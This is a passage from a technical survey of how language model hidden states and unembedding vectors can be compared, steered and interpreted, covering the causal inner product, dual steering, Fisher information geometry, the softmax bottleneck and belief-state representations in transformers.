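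*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, credits the causal inner product with bringing probing and steering into one framework. The toy model shows why they need a shared framework. With the original vectors, steering from "cat" to "dog" by adding the difference between their unembedding vectors to the hidden state lowered the probability of "car" from 0.022 to 0.012. Dividing the hidden state's first coordinate by four and multiplying the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by four leaves all the starting probabilities unchanged, but the same steering method then raises "car" to 0.13. In their later work on softmax, Park and colleagues describe the underlying error as a type mismatch, because the difference between two unembedding vectors is a set of weights for reading hidden states, not a change in a hidden state.

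Multiplying the difference by C⁻¹ converts one into the other. In the original coordinates, this gives the step (−0.65, 0.45). That step raises the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by 0.4, as the simple method did with the original vectors, but the probability of "car" only falls from 0.022 to 0.021. The result is the same in any coordinates.

In the toy model, however, subtracting the average unembedding vector and applying the causal inner product gives every pair of the three tokens a cosine of −0.5. The same would happen for any three tokens in two dimensions that don't lie on a line, because the method turns every triangle into an equilateral one. Making the angles independent of the coordinates has therefore removed all information about which tokens are alike. A real vocabulary has many more tokens than dimensions, so its angles vary, but they depend on which tokens are included in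 the covariance and how they are weighted. The standard version gives a rare fragment the same weight as "the". Weighting tokens by frequency would give different angles that are equally independent of the coordinates.

Distances computed directly from the output distributions do not depend on the choice of coordinates, but those based on the KL divergence give little weight to differences in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

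### Why trained networks still resemble one another

These constructions show what is possible, but training may seldom produce it. Roeder and colleagues tested how similar trained networks are by running about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and comparing the hidden states with a form of canonical correlation. The last layers of the different models matched each other much more closely than three earlier layers did, as expected if the output probabilities constrain only the last layer. Small networks trained to match image patches from CIFAR-10 became more similar with longer training, more data and greater width.

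These results are compatible with the permutation construction. Larger networks and more data may bring the log-probabilities of even unlikely outcomes closer together. But canonical correlation is unaffected by linear changes that alter angles, so two models with a high score may still have different cosines.

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola made a stronger claim in their 2024 paper "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis". They proposed that networks trained on different data and tasks, and even on images and text, are converging on a shared representation of the world. In their main test, they took captioned images, found each image's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and counted how many items the two lists shared. The overlap tended to be larger for better language models. It was still low, at about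 0.16 out of 1 for the best pairs, but well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance with ten neighbours among roughly a thousand items.

Nearest neighbours depend on angles or distances, which the output probabilities of a softmax model do not determine. Any real agreement between networks about nearest neighbours must therefore have another cause. Huh and colleagues offer an explanation based on PMI. They consider an idealised network that learns to tell observations that occur close together from ones that don't. As in word2vec, the best dot product for the embeddings of two observations is their PMI plus a constant. Suppose also that every event produces exactly one image and one description, with no information lost in either. Two images then have the same PMI as their matching descriptions, so the vision and language networks learn the same table of dot products.

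The rescaling problem doesn't arise in this argument because the network compares vectors from a single set only with each other. There is no second set that could be rescaled to cancel a stretch of the first, so fixing all the dot products fixes all the lengths and angles, and only rotations and reflections remain free. A language model's softmax compares hidden states with unembedding vectors, so the argument doesn't directly apply to it. The assumption of lossless observations is also unrealistic, since a caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits millions of different photographs.

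Critics have since questioned the evidence. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues concluded from their CIFAR-10 experiment that similar performance does not guarantee similar representations. They cite a study of linear networks from the same year, by Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe, in support. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, argues that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations have no real resemblance. After correcting for this, Gröger and colleagues found that the convergence reported by measures of overall geometry largely disappeared. The representations still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those items are. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that neighbour agreement between vision and language models also drops sharply when the comparison uses millions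 of items instead of about a thousand, and that the remaining agreement reflects broad categories more than fine detail.

If these critiques are right, the data and the training process give different networks the same coarse neighbourhoods, such as dogs being closer to cats than to cars. That would explain why cats and dogs were always neighbours in the CIFAR-10 models while airplanes and birds were not. But this similarity wouldn't justify treating the exact cosine or distance between two vectors as a fact about the world.

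### What the number of dimensions rules out

The dimensions of the vectors also constrain the probabilities. Suppose the toy vocabulary gains a fourth token, "pet", whose unembedding vector (0.9, 0.3) lies halfway between those for "cat" and "dog". Its logit is always the average of theirs, so in every context

p(pet | x) = √(p(cat | x) p(dog | x))

No hidden state can make "pet" likely while "cat" and "dog" are both unlikely. Moving the vector for "pet" elsewhere would only replace this equation with another. With two dimensions, the log-odds of two tokens against a third determine the hidden state, which determines the probability of every other token. In the smallest GPT-2, the log-odds of 768 suitable tokens against one more determine the probabilities of the remaining 49,488. The identifiability theorem relies on having more tokens than dimensions, and this surplus also restricts the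 distributions the model can produce.

The logits form a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. This table is the product of a table of hidden states and a table of unembedding vectors, so its rank, the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows, is at most d. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, so the rank of the resulting table is at most d + 1. Zhilin Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2018). They argued that natural language depends so much on context that its true table of log-probabilities probably has a much higher rank. They removed the limit by averaging several softmaxes, which improved the predictions of the language models of the time.

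The limit rarely prevents a token from coming first. Even in two dimensions, any number of tokens on a circle can each be the most probable one, if the hidden state points at it. The constraint applies to combinations. In the compass arrangement with "cat" opposite "car", the logits of "cat" and "car" always have the same sum as those of "dog" and "truck", so

p(cat | x) p(car | x) = p(dog | x) p(truck | x)

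If "cat" and "car" are equally likely, neither can have a probability above 0.25. That hardly matters for this pair, because few pictures are ambiguous between the two. But in the rearranged model "cat" is opposite "dog", so the model would predict poorly on a blurry photograph that could be either. Nielsen and colleagues similarly suggest that neighbours were stable in their experiment because separating classes with very similar images would hurt performance. When dimensions are scarce, the vectors of outcomes that compete in the same contexts have to be close together, so probabilities do shape the geometry.

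The rank limit is probably less severe in current models, which have thousands of dimensions, but it can't disappear entirely. *All or None* notes that a softmax model may be unable to match the true distribution of text exactly with any finite number of dimensions. Softmax also gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability, including sequences that never occur in reality.

Because the rank can be computed from outputs, outsiders can find how many dimensions a model's vectors have without seeing the vectors. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues queried OpenAI's public interface and found that the models Ada and Babbage had 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions. They also recovered the models' unembedding tables, except for differences that don't affect the outputs.

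In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Noah Golowich, Allen Liu and Abhishek Shetty (2025) studied whole continuations instead of single tokens. They built tables with prompts as rows and possible responses as columns, and found that low-rank tables approximate them well in a wide range of models. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee this, because the network computes a new hidden state after every token of the response. They also generated a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs for unrelated prompts, some of them nonsensical. This linear structure is in the probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which coordinates a model uses.

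## Distances measured by differences between distributions

In a softmax model, stretching one coordinate of the hidden states and shrinking the same coordinate of the unembedding vectors by the same factor changes the distances between vectors but not the model's predictions. Park and colleagues therefore measure closeness by comparing output distributions. For softmax models, the KL divergence between two of these distributions has a simple geometric form.

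### The KL divergence as a gap above a tangent

Let Z(h) be the softmax denominator at hidden state h. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus log Z(h), which is called the log-normaliser:

log p(y | h) = h · u(y) − log Z(h)

Let P be the distribution at h and Q the one at another hidden state h′. Subtracting their log-probabilities gives

log [P(y) / Q(y)] = log Z(h′) − log Z(h) − u(y) · (h′ − h)

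The KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio, weighted by P. Only u(y) varies with the token, so averaging replaces it with the expected unembedding vector φ(h) = Σ P(y) u(y):

KL(P ‖ Q) = log Z(h′) − log Z(h) − φ(h) · (h′ − h)

φ(h) is also the slope of log Z at h. The last term is therefore the rise we would predict by following the tangent from h to h′, and the KL divergence is the gap between the actual rise and this prediction. In the toy model, log Z rises by 2.09 between (2, 1) and (4, 2), while the tangent predicts 2.04. The gap is 0.05, the KL divergence found earlier for this pair. Between (2, 1) and (3, −1), log Z rises by 0.54 and the tangent predicts 0.27, which leaves a gap of 0.27.

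A gap of this kind between a convex function and its tangent is called a Bregman divergence. If we replace log Z with half the squared length of h, the same construction gives half the squared Euclidean distance. The curvature of log Z depends on which tokens are likely, so it varies between directions and between points. If it were the same in all directions and at all points, Euclidean distance would be the right measure.

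### The expected unembedding vector

The vector φ(h) gives each hidden state a second set of coordinates. For the hidden state (2, 1), it is 0.44 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.54 times the vector for "dog" plus 0.02 times the vector for "car", or about (0.87, 0.30). If the unembedding vectors use all the available dimensions, as the diversity condition requires, no two hidden states share the same φ, so either set of coordinates identifies the distribution.

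A hidden state can be arbitrarily long, but φ is a weighted average of the unembedding vectors, so it stays in the region between them, which is a triangle in the toy model. Doubling the hidden state from (2, 1) to (4, 2) moves φ only from (0.87, 0.30) to (0.88, 0.36), because the probabilities hardly change.

Adding the KL divergences in both directions combines the two sets of coordinates:

KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P) = (φ(h′) − φ(h)) · (h′ − h)

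For (2, 1) and (4, 2), the right-hand side is (0.009, 0.057) · (2, 1) = 0.075, which is the sum of the 0.052 and 0.023 calculated earlier. The formula takes the dot product of the change in the expected unembedding vector and the change in the hidden state, whereas squared Euclidean distance is the dot product of the change in the hidden state with itself.

### The cost of a small step

For a small step δ from h, the KL divergence is approximately

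KL ≈ ½ δᵀ C(h) δ

where C(h) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. Statisticians call it the Fisher information matrix. Unlike the covariance in the standard causal inner product, which is the same in every context, C(h) changes with the prediction.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, interpret δᵀ C(h) δ as the variance of the changes that the step makes to the logits, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. If every logit changes by the same amount, the variance is zero and the output probabilities stay the same. The step from (2, 1) to (3, −1) changes the logits of "cat", "dog" and "car" by 1, −0.4 and 2. The equally long step to (4, 2) changes them by 2, 2.2 and −1. This second step changes the output probabilities less because the logits of the two likely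 tokens rise by almost the same amount.

Half the variance is 0.27 for the step to (3, −1), close to the true divergence. For the step to (4, 2), it is 0.11, about twice the true divergence. This estimate is too high because much of the variance comes from "car", whose probability falls along the way, and the approximation uses only the probabilities at the start. If the same step is shortened to a tenth of its length, the approximation gives 0.0011, and the true divergence is 0.0010.

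### What a change of coordinates leaves alone

When an invertible matrix changes the coordinates without changing any probability, the step δ changes with the hidden states and C(h) changes with the unembedding vectors, but these changes cancel in δᵀ C(h) δ. Adding a fixed vector to every unembedding vector φ doesn't change the covariance, because the differences between the vectors stay the same. The KL divergence must also stay the same under both changes, since it depends only on the probabilities.

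The KL divergence is asymmetric, but the covariance also leads to a true distance. If we add up the lengths of many small steps and take the shortest path between two distributions, the result is the Fisher–Rao distance:

d(P, Q) = 2 arccos Σ √(P(y) Q(y))

In the toy model, the distribution at (2, 1) is 0.25 from the one at (4, 2) and 0.73 from the one at (3, −1), though the hidden state at (2, 1) is the same Euclidean distance from the other two. The Fisher–Rao distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so Tversky's objections apply if it is used to model human similarity judgements.

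Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, cites a theorem by Chentsov as a reason to prefer the Fisher–Rao metric. According to the theorem, this metric is the only way of measuring small steps, apart from its overall scale, that stays the same under all transformations that preserve statistical information.

Picozzi used these distances to compare ten language models of several architectures, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. For each model, he calculated the distances between its next-token distributions in the same set of contexts, then checked whether the rankings of context pairs by distance were similar across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88. When he used distances between hidden states instead, it was 0.62 for middle layers and 0.61 for the last layer.

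As Picozzi points out, the high agreement is partly expected, because the models learned to predict the same kind of text and accurate models must make similar predictions. The result supports comparing models through their outputs, but it doesn't show that hidden vectors agree more than earlier studies found.

### Two midpoints

The two sets of coordinates define two straight lines between any pair of hidden states. One is straight in the space of hidden states. The other is straight in the space of expected unembedding vectors and is usually curved in the space of hidden states. Their midpoints can give very different predictions.

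Suppose that after a text about France, a model assigns probabilities of 0.30 to "the", 0.69 to "Paris" and 0.01 to "Berlin". After a text about Germany, the probabilities of "Paris" and "Berlin" are swapped. Halfway between the two hidden states, each logit is the average of its two values, so each probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its two values. The geometric mean is √(0.30 × 0.30) = 0.30 for "the" and √(0.69 × 0.01) = 0.083 for each city. Dividing by their sum, 0.466, gives probabilities of about 0.64 for "the" and 0.18 for each city. The most likely token is now "the", although its probability was only 0.30 after each text.

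Halfway between the expected unembedding vectors, the probabilities are simply averaged, so "the" keeps its 0.30 and each city gets 0.35.

| Midpoint of | the | Paris | Berlin | KL(midpoint ‖ either end) | KL(either end ‖ midpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Expected unembedding vectors | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.01 | 0.43 |

The last two columns illustrate a result that Park and colleagues prove. The midpoint of the hidden states has the smallest total KL divergence from itself to the two ends. This divergence is large when the midpoint gives a high probability to a token that is unlikely at one end, so the midpoint favours tokens that are plausible at both ends. The midpoint of the expected vectors minimises the total divergence in the other direction, which is large when the midpoint gives a low probability to a token that is likely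 at one end. It therefore keeps the most likely tokens from both ends. Park and colleagues compare the first midpoint to the logical operator AND and the second to OR.

They found the same pattern in real models. Halfway between the vectors for the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog", an image–caption model gave a picture of a black-and-white dog a much higher probability than at either end. On the other path, the probability stayed spread over pictures that suited either caption.

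Park and colleagues describe the second path as a linear mixture of the two distributions. This is exact in our example, where three tokens need only two dimensions. A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so it usually can't produce the exact average. When we added the token "pet" to the toy vocabulary, its probability always had to be the geometric mean of the probabilities of "cat" and "dog". The average of two distributions that satisfy this constraint generally doesn't satisfy it. In such cases, the midpoint of the expected vectors gives the distribution Q that minimizes KL(average ‖ Q) among those the model can produce.

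### Word vectors as points among distributions

Researchers applied this idea to word embeddings before they applied it to language models. *Natural Alpha Embeddings* (Volpi and Malagò, 2019) applied information geometry to the softmax version of skip-gram, in which each word has a probability distribution over its neighbours. With the output vectors held fixed, a word's input vector determines that distribution, just as a hidden state determines a language model's distribution over the next token.

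Volpi and Malagò represent each word by the direction from a chosen reference distribution to the distribution of the word's neighbours. A parameter α determines which paths between distributions count as straight. Straight paths average the logarithms of probabilities when α is 1, like the line between hidden states, and average the probabilities themselves when α is −1. If α is 1 and the reference gives every word the same probability, the representation reduces to the ordinary word vector.

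The Fisher matrix then replaces the identity matrix in the formula for the cosine. The ordinary cosine gives the same result if the covariance of the output vectors is equal in all directions. The paper also shows that solving analogies by ordinary vector arithmetic is equivalent to matching ratios of neighbour probabilities if the output vectors vary equally in all directions and the softmax denominator is nearly the same for every word.

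Volpi and Malagò (2020), in *Evaluating Natural Alpha Embeddings on Intrinsic and Extrinsic Tasks*, tested the method on GloVe vectors trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. Across the word similarity tests, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.63 with the Fisher matrix and the limit of very negative α. Accuracy on analogies rose from 70.9% to 74.4%, but the best method used the identity matrix, so the Fisher matrix can't explain that gain. Document classification improved by about one percentage point or less. The tests varied α, the reference distribution and the matrix, so they support the wider family of methods more than the Fisher matrix in particular.

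### Steering with a probe

The two kinds of coordinates matter most when researchers use a probe to steer. For a concept W, a linear probe with weights β gives the probability

p(W | h) = σ(β · h + b)

The usual method adds a multiple of β, the probe's weights, to the hidden state. This raises the probe's score, but it makes the type mismatch mentioned earlier, because weights and changes in a hidden state are different kinds of quantity, like prices and the amounts in a shopping basket. If we measure rice in grams instead of kilograms, the amount in the basket becomes 1,000 times larger and the price per unit 1,000 times smaller, while the bill stays the same. Adding the price to the amount would give a different amount of rice depending on the units.

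Unembedding vectors are also weights for scoring hidden states, and φ is an average of them. It therefore makes sense to add β to φ, which is what Park and colleagues call dual steering:

φ(h_new) = φ(h) + tβ

Dual steering reaches a given probe score with the least change to the output, measured by KL(P ‖ P′), where P is the original distribution and P′ is the distribution at the new hidden state h′. The gradient of this divergence with respect to h′ is φ(h′) − φ(h). At the minimum, no small move that preserves the probe score can reduce the divergence further, so the gradient must be parallel to β, as it is in dual steering.

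In the toy model, we use u(dog) − u(cat) as the probe and steer until "dog" has 95% of the combined probability of "dog" and "cat". The table compares the methods and includes ordinary steering after we divide the hidden state's first coordinate by 4 and multiply that of each unembedding vector by 4.

| | cat | dog | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.022 |
| Ordinary steering, original vectors | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0002 |
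| Ordinary steering, rescaled vectors | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Dual steering, either set of vectors | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.022 |

All three attempts reach the target, making "dog" 19 times as likely as "cat". But with the rescaled vectors, ordinary steering makes "car" the most likely token. Dual steering moves probability from "cat" to "dog" without changing the probability of "car". This exact result depends on the toy model having only three tokens. In a larger vocabulary, dual steering generally reduces the side effects without eliminating them.

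Park and colleagues define side effects by grouping tokens into pairs that differ only in the concept. After "He is my", for example, steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing that of "friend". Suppose that the odds of the female word against the male one are the same in every pair. The KL divergence then splits into two parts:

KL(P ‖ P′) = m × KL(concept) + KL(everything else)

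Here m is the total probability of the paired tokens before steering, and "everything else" treats each pair as a single token. If the probe score determines the concept's probability, the concept term is the same for every distribution with the desired score, so minimising the whole divergence also minimises the side effects.

The argument fails for KL(P′ ‖ P), the divergence associated with straight lines between hidden states. There, m is the total probability of the pairs after steering, so a method can reduce the first term by moving probability from the pairs to other words, such as "friend".

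### Tests on text and images

Park and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma-3-4B, a language model from Google, and MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images. In Gemma, they steered verbs from the base form to the third person, the "-ing" form or the past tense, and words from English to French. In MetaCLIP-2, the caption's vector takes the place of the hidden state, and each image's vector takes the place of an unembedding vector. The concepts they steered included the colours of drawn shapes and the objects in photographs, such as from dog to cat and from carrot to broccoli.

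They made two probes for each concept. One was the difference between the average hidden states of examples with and without the concept. The other was the corresponding difference between the average expected unembedding vectors. As they steered, they measured three side effects:

- The total probability of the paired tokens or images, which should stay constant.
- The KL divergence between the distributions before and after steering, with each pair treated as one item.
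- The change in the ranking of those items, with more weight on likely items and high ranks.

Both methods could raise the target concept's probability to nearly 1, but dual steering generally had smaller side effects on all three measures. For the text "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while ordinary steering gave a lot of it to the word "to" along the way. When the researchers steered the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, ordinary steering temporarily made a picture of a cat and a dog together the most likely match.

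Dual steering is designed to minimise a quantity close to the KL measure, which partly explains its advantage on that measure. The rankings are a more independent check.

Ordinary steering sometimes did about as well as dual steering on the KL measure. This happened when the total probability of the pairs stayed nearly constant, as it often did when the steering direction was the difference between average hidden states. Even then, the rankings of other tokens could shift considerably. This direction's success with ordinary steering fits the argument about types of vectors, because a difference between hidden states is suitable to add to a hidden state. But by the same argument, dual steering should do badly with this direction, because it adds the difference to an expected unembedding vector. Dual steering still preserved other concepts better overall, so the mismatch of types can't fully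 explain the results.

### Logit differences are not probabilities

Some earlier work, including the work that introduced the causal inner product, judged steering by its effect on differences between logits. A change from male to female might raise the logit of "queen" relative to "king" while leaving the difference between "king" and "King" unchanged. Park and colleagues object that logit differences are not probabilities. A constant difference between two tokens' logits fixes the ratio of their probabilities, but both probabilities can fall to almost zero if another token's logit rises. In the toy model, both versions of ordinary steering raised the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by 2.74, but the probability of "car" ended up at 0.0002 in one and 0.76 in the other.

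Log-odds also don't indicate how much a change matters. Adding 2.3 to a token's log-odds against all others raises its probability from 0.1% to 1%, or from 50% to 91%.

This property can be useful for finding out how a network produces its answer. In activation patching, researchers replace part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from another input and observe how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends measures that are continuous and linear in the logits, because they reflect the effects of components that each contribute a little. In an example with GPT-2, a modest increase in the logit difference appeared as a jump in probability.

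Probabilities can also hide components that work against an answer, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues. The paper shows that probability and logit difference can disagree about which parts of a text matter. For recalled facts in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject's name appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, notes that an answer's probability can be near zero whether its logit is average or far below average, and reports both measures.

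The objection by Park and colleagues is therefore right about side effects, which are changes in what the model is likely to output. It doesn't count against using logit differences to trace how parts of a network contribute to a particular choice.

### Probes, dominant tokens and earlier layers

The proof for dual steering requires all hidden states with the same probe score to give the concept the same probability. Park and colleagues call this a stringent requirement, and their data don't fully satisfy it. At a given probe score, hidden states produced by dual steering usually had a lower concept probability than hidden states from real text. The assumption that all pairs have the same odds may also fail.

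A numerical problem arises when one token, or a few similar ones, have nearly all the probability. The covariance matrix then has almost no variation in some directions. If only "father" and "uncle" are likely, for example, it contains hardly any information about the direction from "father" to "mother", and the equation for the steering step,

C(h) δ = εβ

where ε is a small number, may have no solution. The researchers therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix to C(h). When the probe direction is missing from the covariance, this pushes the hidden state towards more varied predictions until the direction becomes usable.

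The identity matrix, however, treats all coordinates alike, so it brings back some dependence on the choice of coordinates. Picozzi tested a similar correction under several changes of coordinates. The direction stayed the same if the added matrix was transformed along with the coordinates, but changed substantially if that matrix was reset to the identity.

The mathematics also covers only hidden states that enter a softmax directly, while most steering takes place in earlier layers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend it with the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in an earlier layer on the last hidden state. A step δ in the earlier layer becomes Jδ in the last one, so its cost is

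KL ≈ ½ δᵀ Jᵀ C J δ

Picozzi compared this formula's predictions with the actual change in output for small steps at several depths in 11 models. The ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the output's sensitivity to steps was concentrated in an effective number of about 18 directions at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. Equally long steps can therefore have very different effects on the output. Wang and colleagues steered verbs between grammatical forms and measured the side effect as the KL divergence among unrelated tokens. Replacing their matrix with the identity increased this divergence by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the factors were 1.79 and 2.45.

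Picozzi reports much larger reductions, with 11 to 127 times less divergence accumulated along the steering path. But he measured the total change in the output, which the method directly minimises, whereas Wang and colleagues left out the tokens that steering was meant to change.

In the two larger models, the advantage was no longer significant about three quarters of the way through the layers, and Picozzi also found that it shrinks towards the output. So in some models, the correction may help least near the last layer, where its mathematics is simplest. But Park and colleagues found clear benefits at Gemma's last layer, and Wang and colleagues found them at every layer they tested in GPT-2 Small.

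Text generation is more complicated because a change to one token affects everything the model writes afterwards. Entesari and colleagues prove that for small steering vectors and a fixed response length, the covariance matrices still give a good approximation to the slope of the KL divergence for the whole response. They used the matrices to penalise disruptive steering while searching for high-reward responses. Their method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, and its responses were about as diverse and coherent as those produced by choosing the best of many unsteered responses.

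This result concerns the effects of steering. The distance between two next-token distributions does not measure everything the model has inferred from the text. After "1, 2", for example, a model that assigns nearly all its probability to plain counting and one that assigns equal probability to counting and the Fibonacci series both predict "3", so the distance between their next-token distributions is zero.

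## Hidden states as beliefs about what produced the text

In the counting example, the next-token distribution leaves out the belief state, which here is the probability of each rule that could have produced the numbers. "Belief" is a technical term and doesn't imply that a network has opinions. For simple artificial sources, researchers can calculate the correct belief state after every token and check whether a network's hidden states contain it.

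### Two coins

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Before any toss, the belief in each coin is 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each coin by that coin's probability of producing the observed toss, then rescales the products so they add up to 1. After one head, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the belief in the first coin is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The probability of another head is the average of the two coins' probabilities of heads, weighted by the belief in each coin: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

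| Tosses so far | Belief in the first coin | Log-odds of that belief | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| heads | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.68 |
| heads, heads | 0.94 | 2.77 | 0.76 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.68 |

Each head adds log 4 (about 1.39) to the log-odds, and each tail subtracts the same amount, so the belief depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

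In this example, the belief can be calculated from the next-token probability, because the probability of heads is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the belief. This isn't possible if one source writes "a" then "b" and another writes "a" then "c". The probability that the first token is "a" is 1 whether the sources are equally likely or an earlier clue has made the first source 90% likely. The clue only affects the prediction for the second token, where "b" has a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

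Beliefs can also differ in how quickly new evidence changes them. If a fair coin is added to the first two, and all three are equally likely at the start, the belief that the fair coin is being tossed is 0.44 after one head and one tail, and 0.98 after ten of each. The next toss has a 0.5 probability of heads in both cases. But if it lands heads, the probability of heads on the following toss rises to 0.60 in the first case and stays at 0.50 in the second.

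### What a predictor has to keep

A summary s of a sequence is called a predictive sufficient statistic if it is as good for prediction as the whole sequence:

p(next token | whole sequence) = p(next token | s)

For the first two coins, the number of heads minus the number of tails is such a summary. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, argue that the hidden state of a good next-token predictor should be one too. The last layers compute the prediction from the hidden state, so if the predictions are perfect, the hidden state must contain everything in the sequence that bears on the next token. They identify suitable summaries in three settings:

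- The order of the tokens doesn't matter, as with independent draws from a normal distribution whose mean and spread are unknown. The average and variance of the draws so far are enough, together with their number.
- Each token depends on a hidden state of the source, which changes along the sequence. The belief about the source's next state is enough.
- The tokens come independently from one of a fixed list of sources, as with the coins. The belief about which source it is, is enough.

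In the last two settings, the argument shows that a belief state would be sufficient for the prediction, but not that the network needs one. A hidden state containing only the next-token distribution would also satisfy the equation. Any need to store a full belief must therefore come from predicting later tokens. A recurrent network passes a single vector from each position to the next, so it must keep the clue about the two sources while it predicts "a", or it can't predict "b" correctly afterwards. A transformer can instead use attention to return to the clue at the next position and work out the belief again, so experiments are needed to determine what its hidden states contain.

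Zhang and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on sequences from each kind of source and used probes to look for the expected summaries. For numbers from a normal distribution, the probe recovered the mean and the spread, even in sequences centred on a different value from those in training. Probes could recover the tenth number exactly from the hidden state at that position, but the nine earlier numbers only roughly, so the network had not simply memorised the list.

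For a source with four hidden states and 64 tokens, the probe was 90.8% accurate for the belief about the source's next state. After the network read the next token, accuracy fell to 66.6% for this outdated belief and was 86.5% for the updated one. Zhang and colleagues also tried to decode a related quantity that isn't needed for prediction, the source's state on the single most probable path through the hidden states. Accuracy for this state was 59.8% before the token and 80.8% after it. The lower accuracy before the token is weak evidence that the network favors information needed for prediction, because the path depends on a token the network hadn't yet read. After the token, the gap between 86.5% and 80.8% is smaller than the variation between training runs.

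The hardest test had 784 possible sources, each a rectangle on a grid, and the network received random points from inside one of them. The probe had to recover a list of 784 probabilities from 128 numbers. It identified the correct rectangle 87.3% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. On a grid with unequal spacing, the figures were 66% and 88.5%. The probe could identify the rectangle even if the network stored only four numbers instead of 784 probabilities. The highest and lowest coordinates of the points in each direction already give the rectangle's approximate edges, and a linear probe with a softmax can pick the nearest rectangle from them. These four numbers are a sufficient statistic, which can contain the same information as a belief state in a very different geometric form.

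### A fractal of beliefs

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted the geometric form itself. The residual stream is another name for the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. The study's sources are hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. The two-coin example becomes a hidden Markov model if the person secretly swaps the coins with a probability of 0.1 after each toss.

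For each token x, a table T(x) gives the probability of emitting x and moving from one hidden state to another. If the belief is a row vector η, the update is

η′ = η T(x) / (the sum of the entries of η T(x))

For heads, the rows of the table are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying the starting belief (0.5, 0.5) by this table gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives the new belief (0.74, 0.26). The belief in the first coin is lower than the earlier 0.8 because the person may have swapped the coins. The order of the tosses now matters too, because an older toss is weaker evidence about the current coin. The belief in the first coin is 0.43 after heads then tails, and 0.57 after tails then heads.

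The main source in the study, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle, called a simplex, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token's update squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Further tokens produce copies within those copies, so the beliefs that can occur form a fractal.

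Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with 64-entry hidden states on Mess3 and used linear regression to look for the triangle:

b ≈ W a + c

Here a is the last hidden state, b is the correct belief, and W and c are the matrix and vector that minimise the squared error. The projected hidden states formed the predicted fractal, with a typical error of about 0.02.

A regression with many inputs can produce a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

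The Mess3 result still doesn't show that hidden states contain more than a next-token prediction, because in Mess3 different beliefs give different next-token probabilities, and distances between the beliefs match distances between the predictions. In a second source, the Random–Random–XOR process, different beliefs can give the same next-token probabilities. The process emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 0 if the first two are the same and 1 if they differ. Whether the first bit is 0 or 1, the second is equally likely to be either, so the next-token probabilities are the same. The beliefs still differ, because the first bit affects which third bit will follow a given second bit. An observer must also work out where each group of three bits begins, which brings the number of possible belief states to 36.

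Distances between the belief representations in the transformer closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched distances between next-token distributions (R² = 0.31). The regression only worked when the researchers joined the vectors from all layers into one, because no single layer, including the last, contained the beliefs. This makes sense because the last layer only has to predict the next token, while later positions can use attention to retrieve information from earlier layers.

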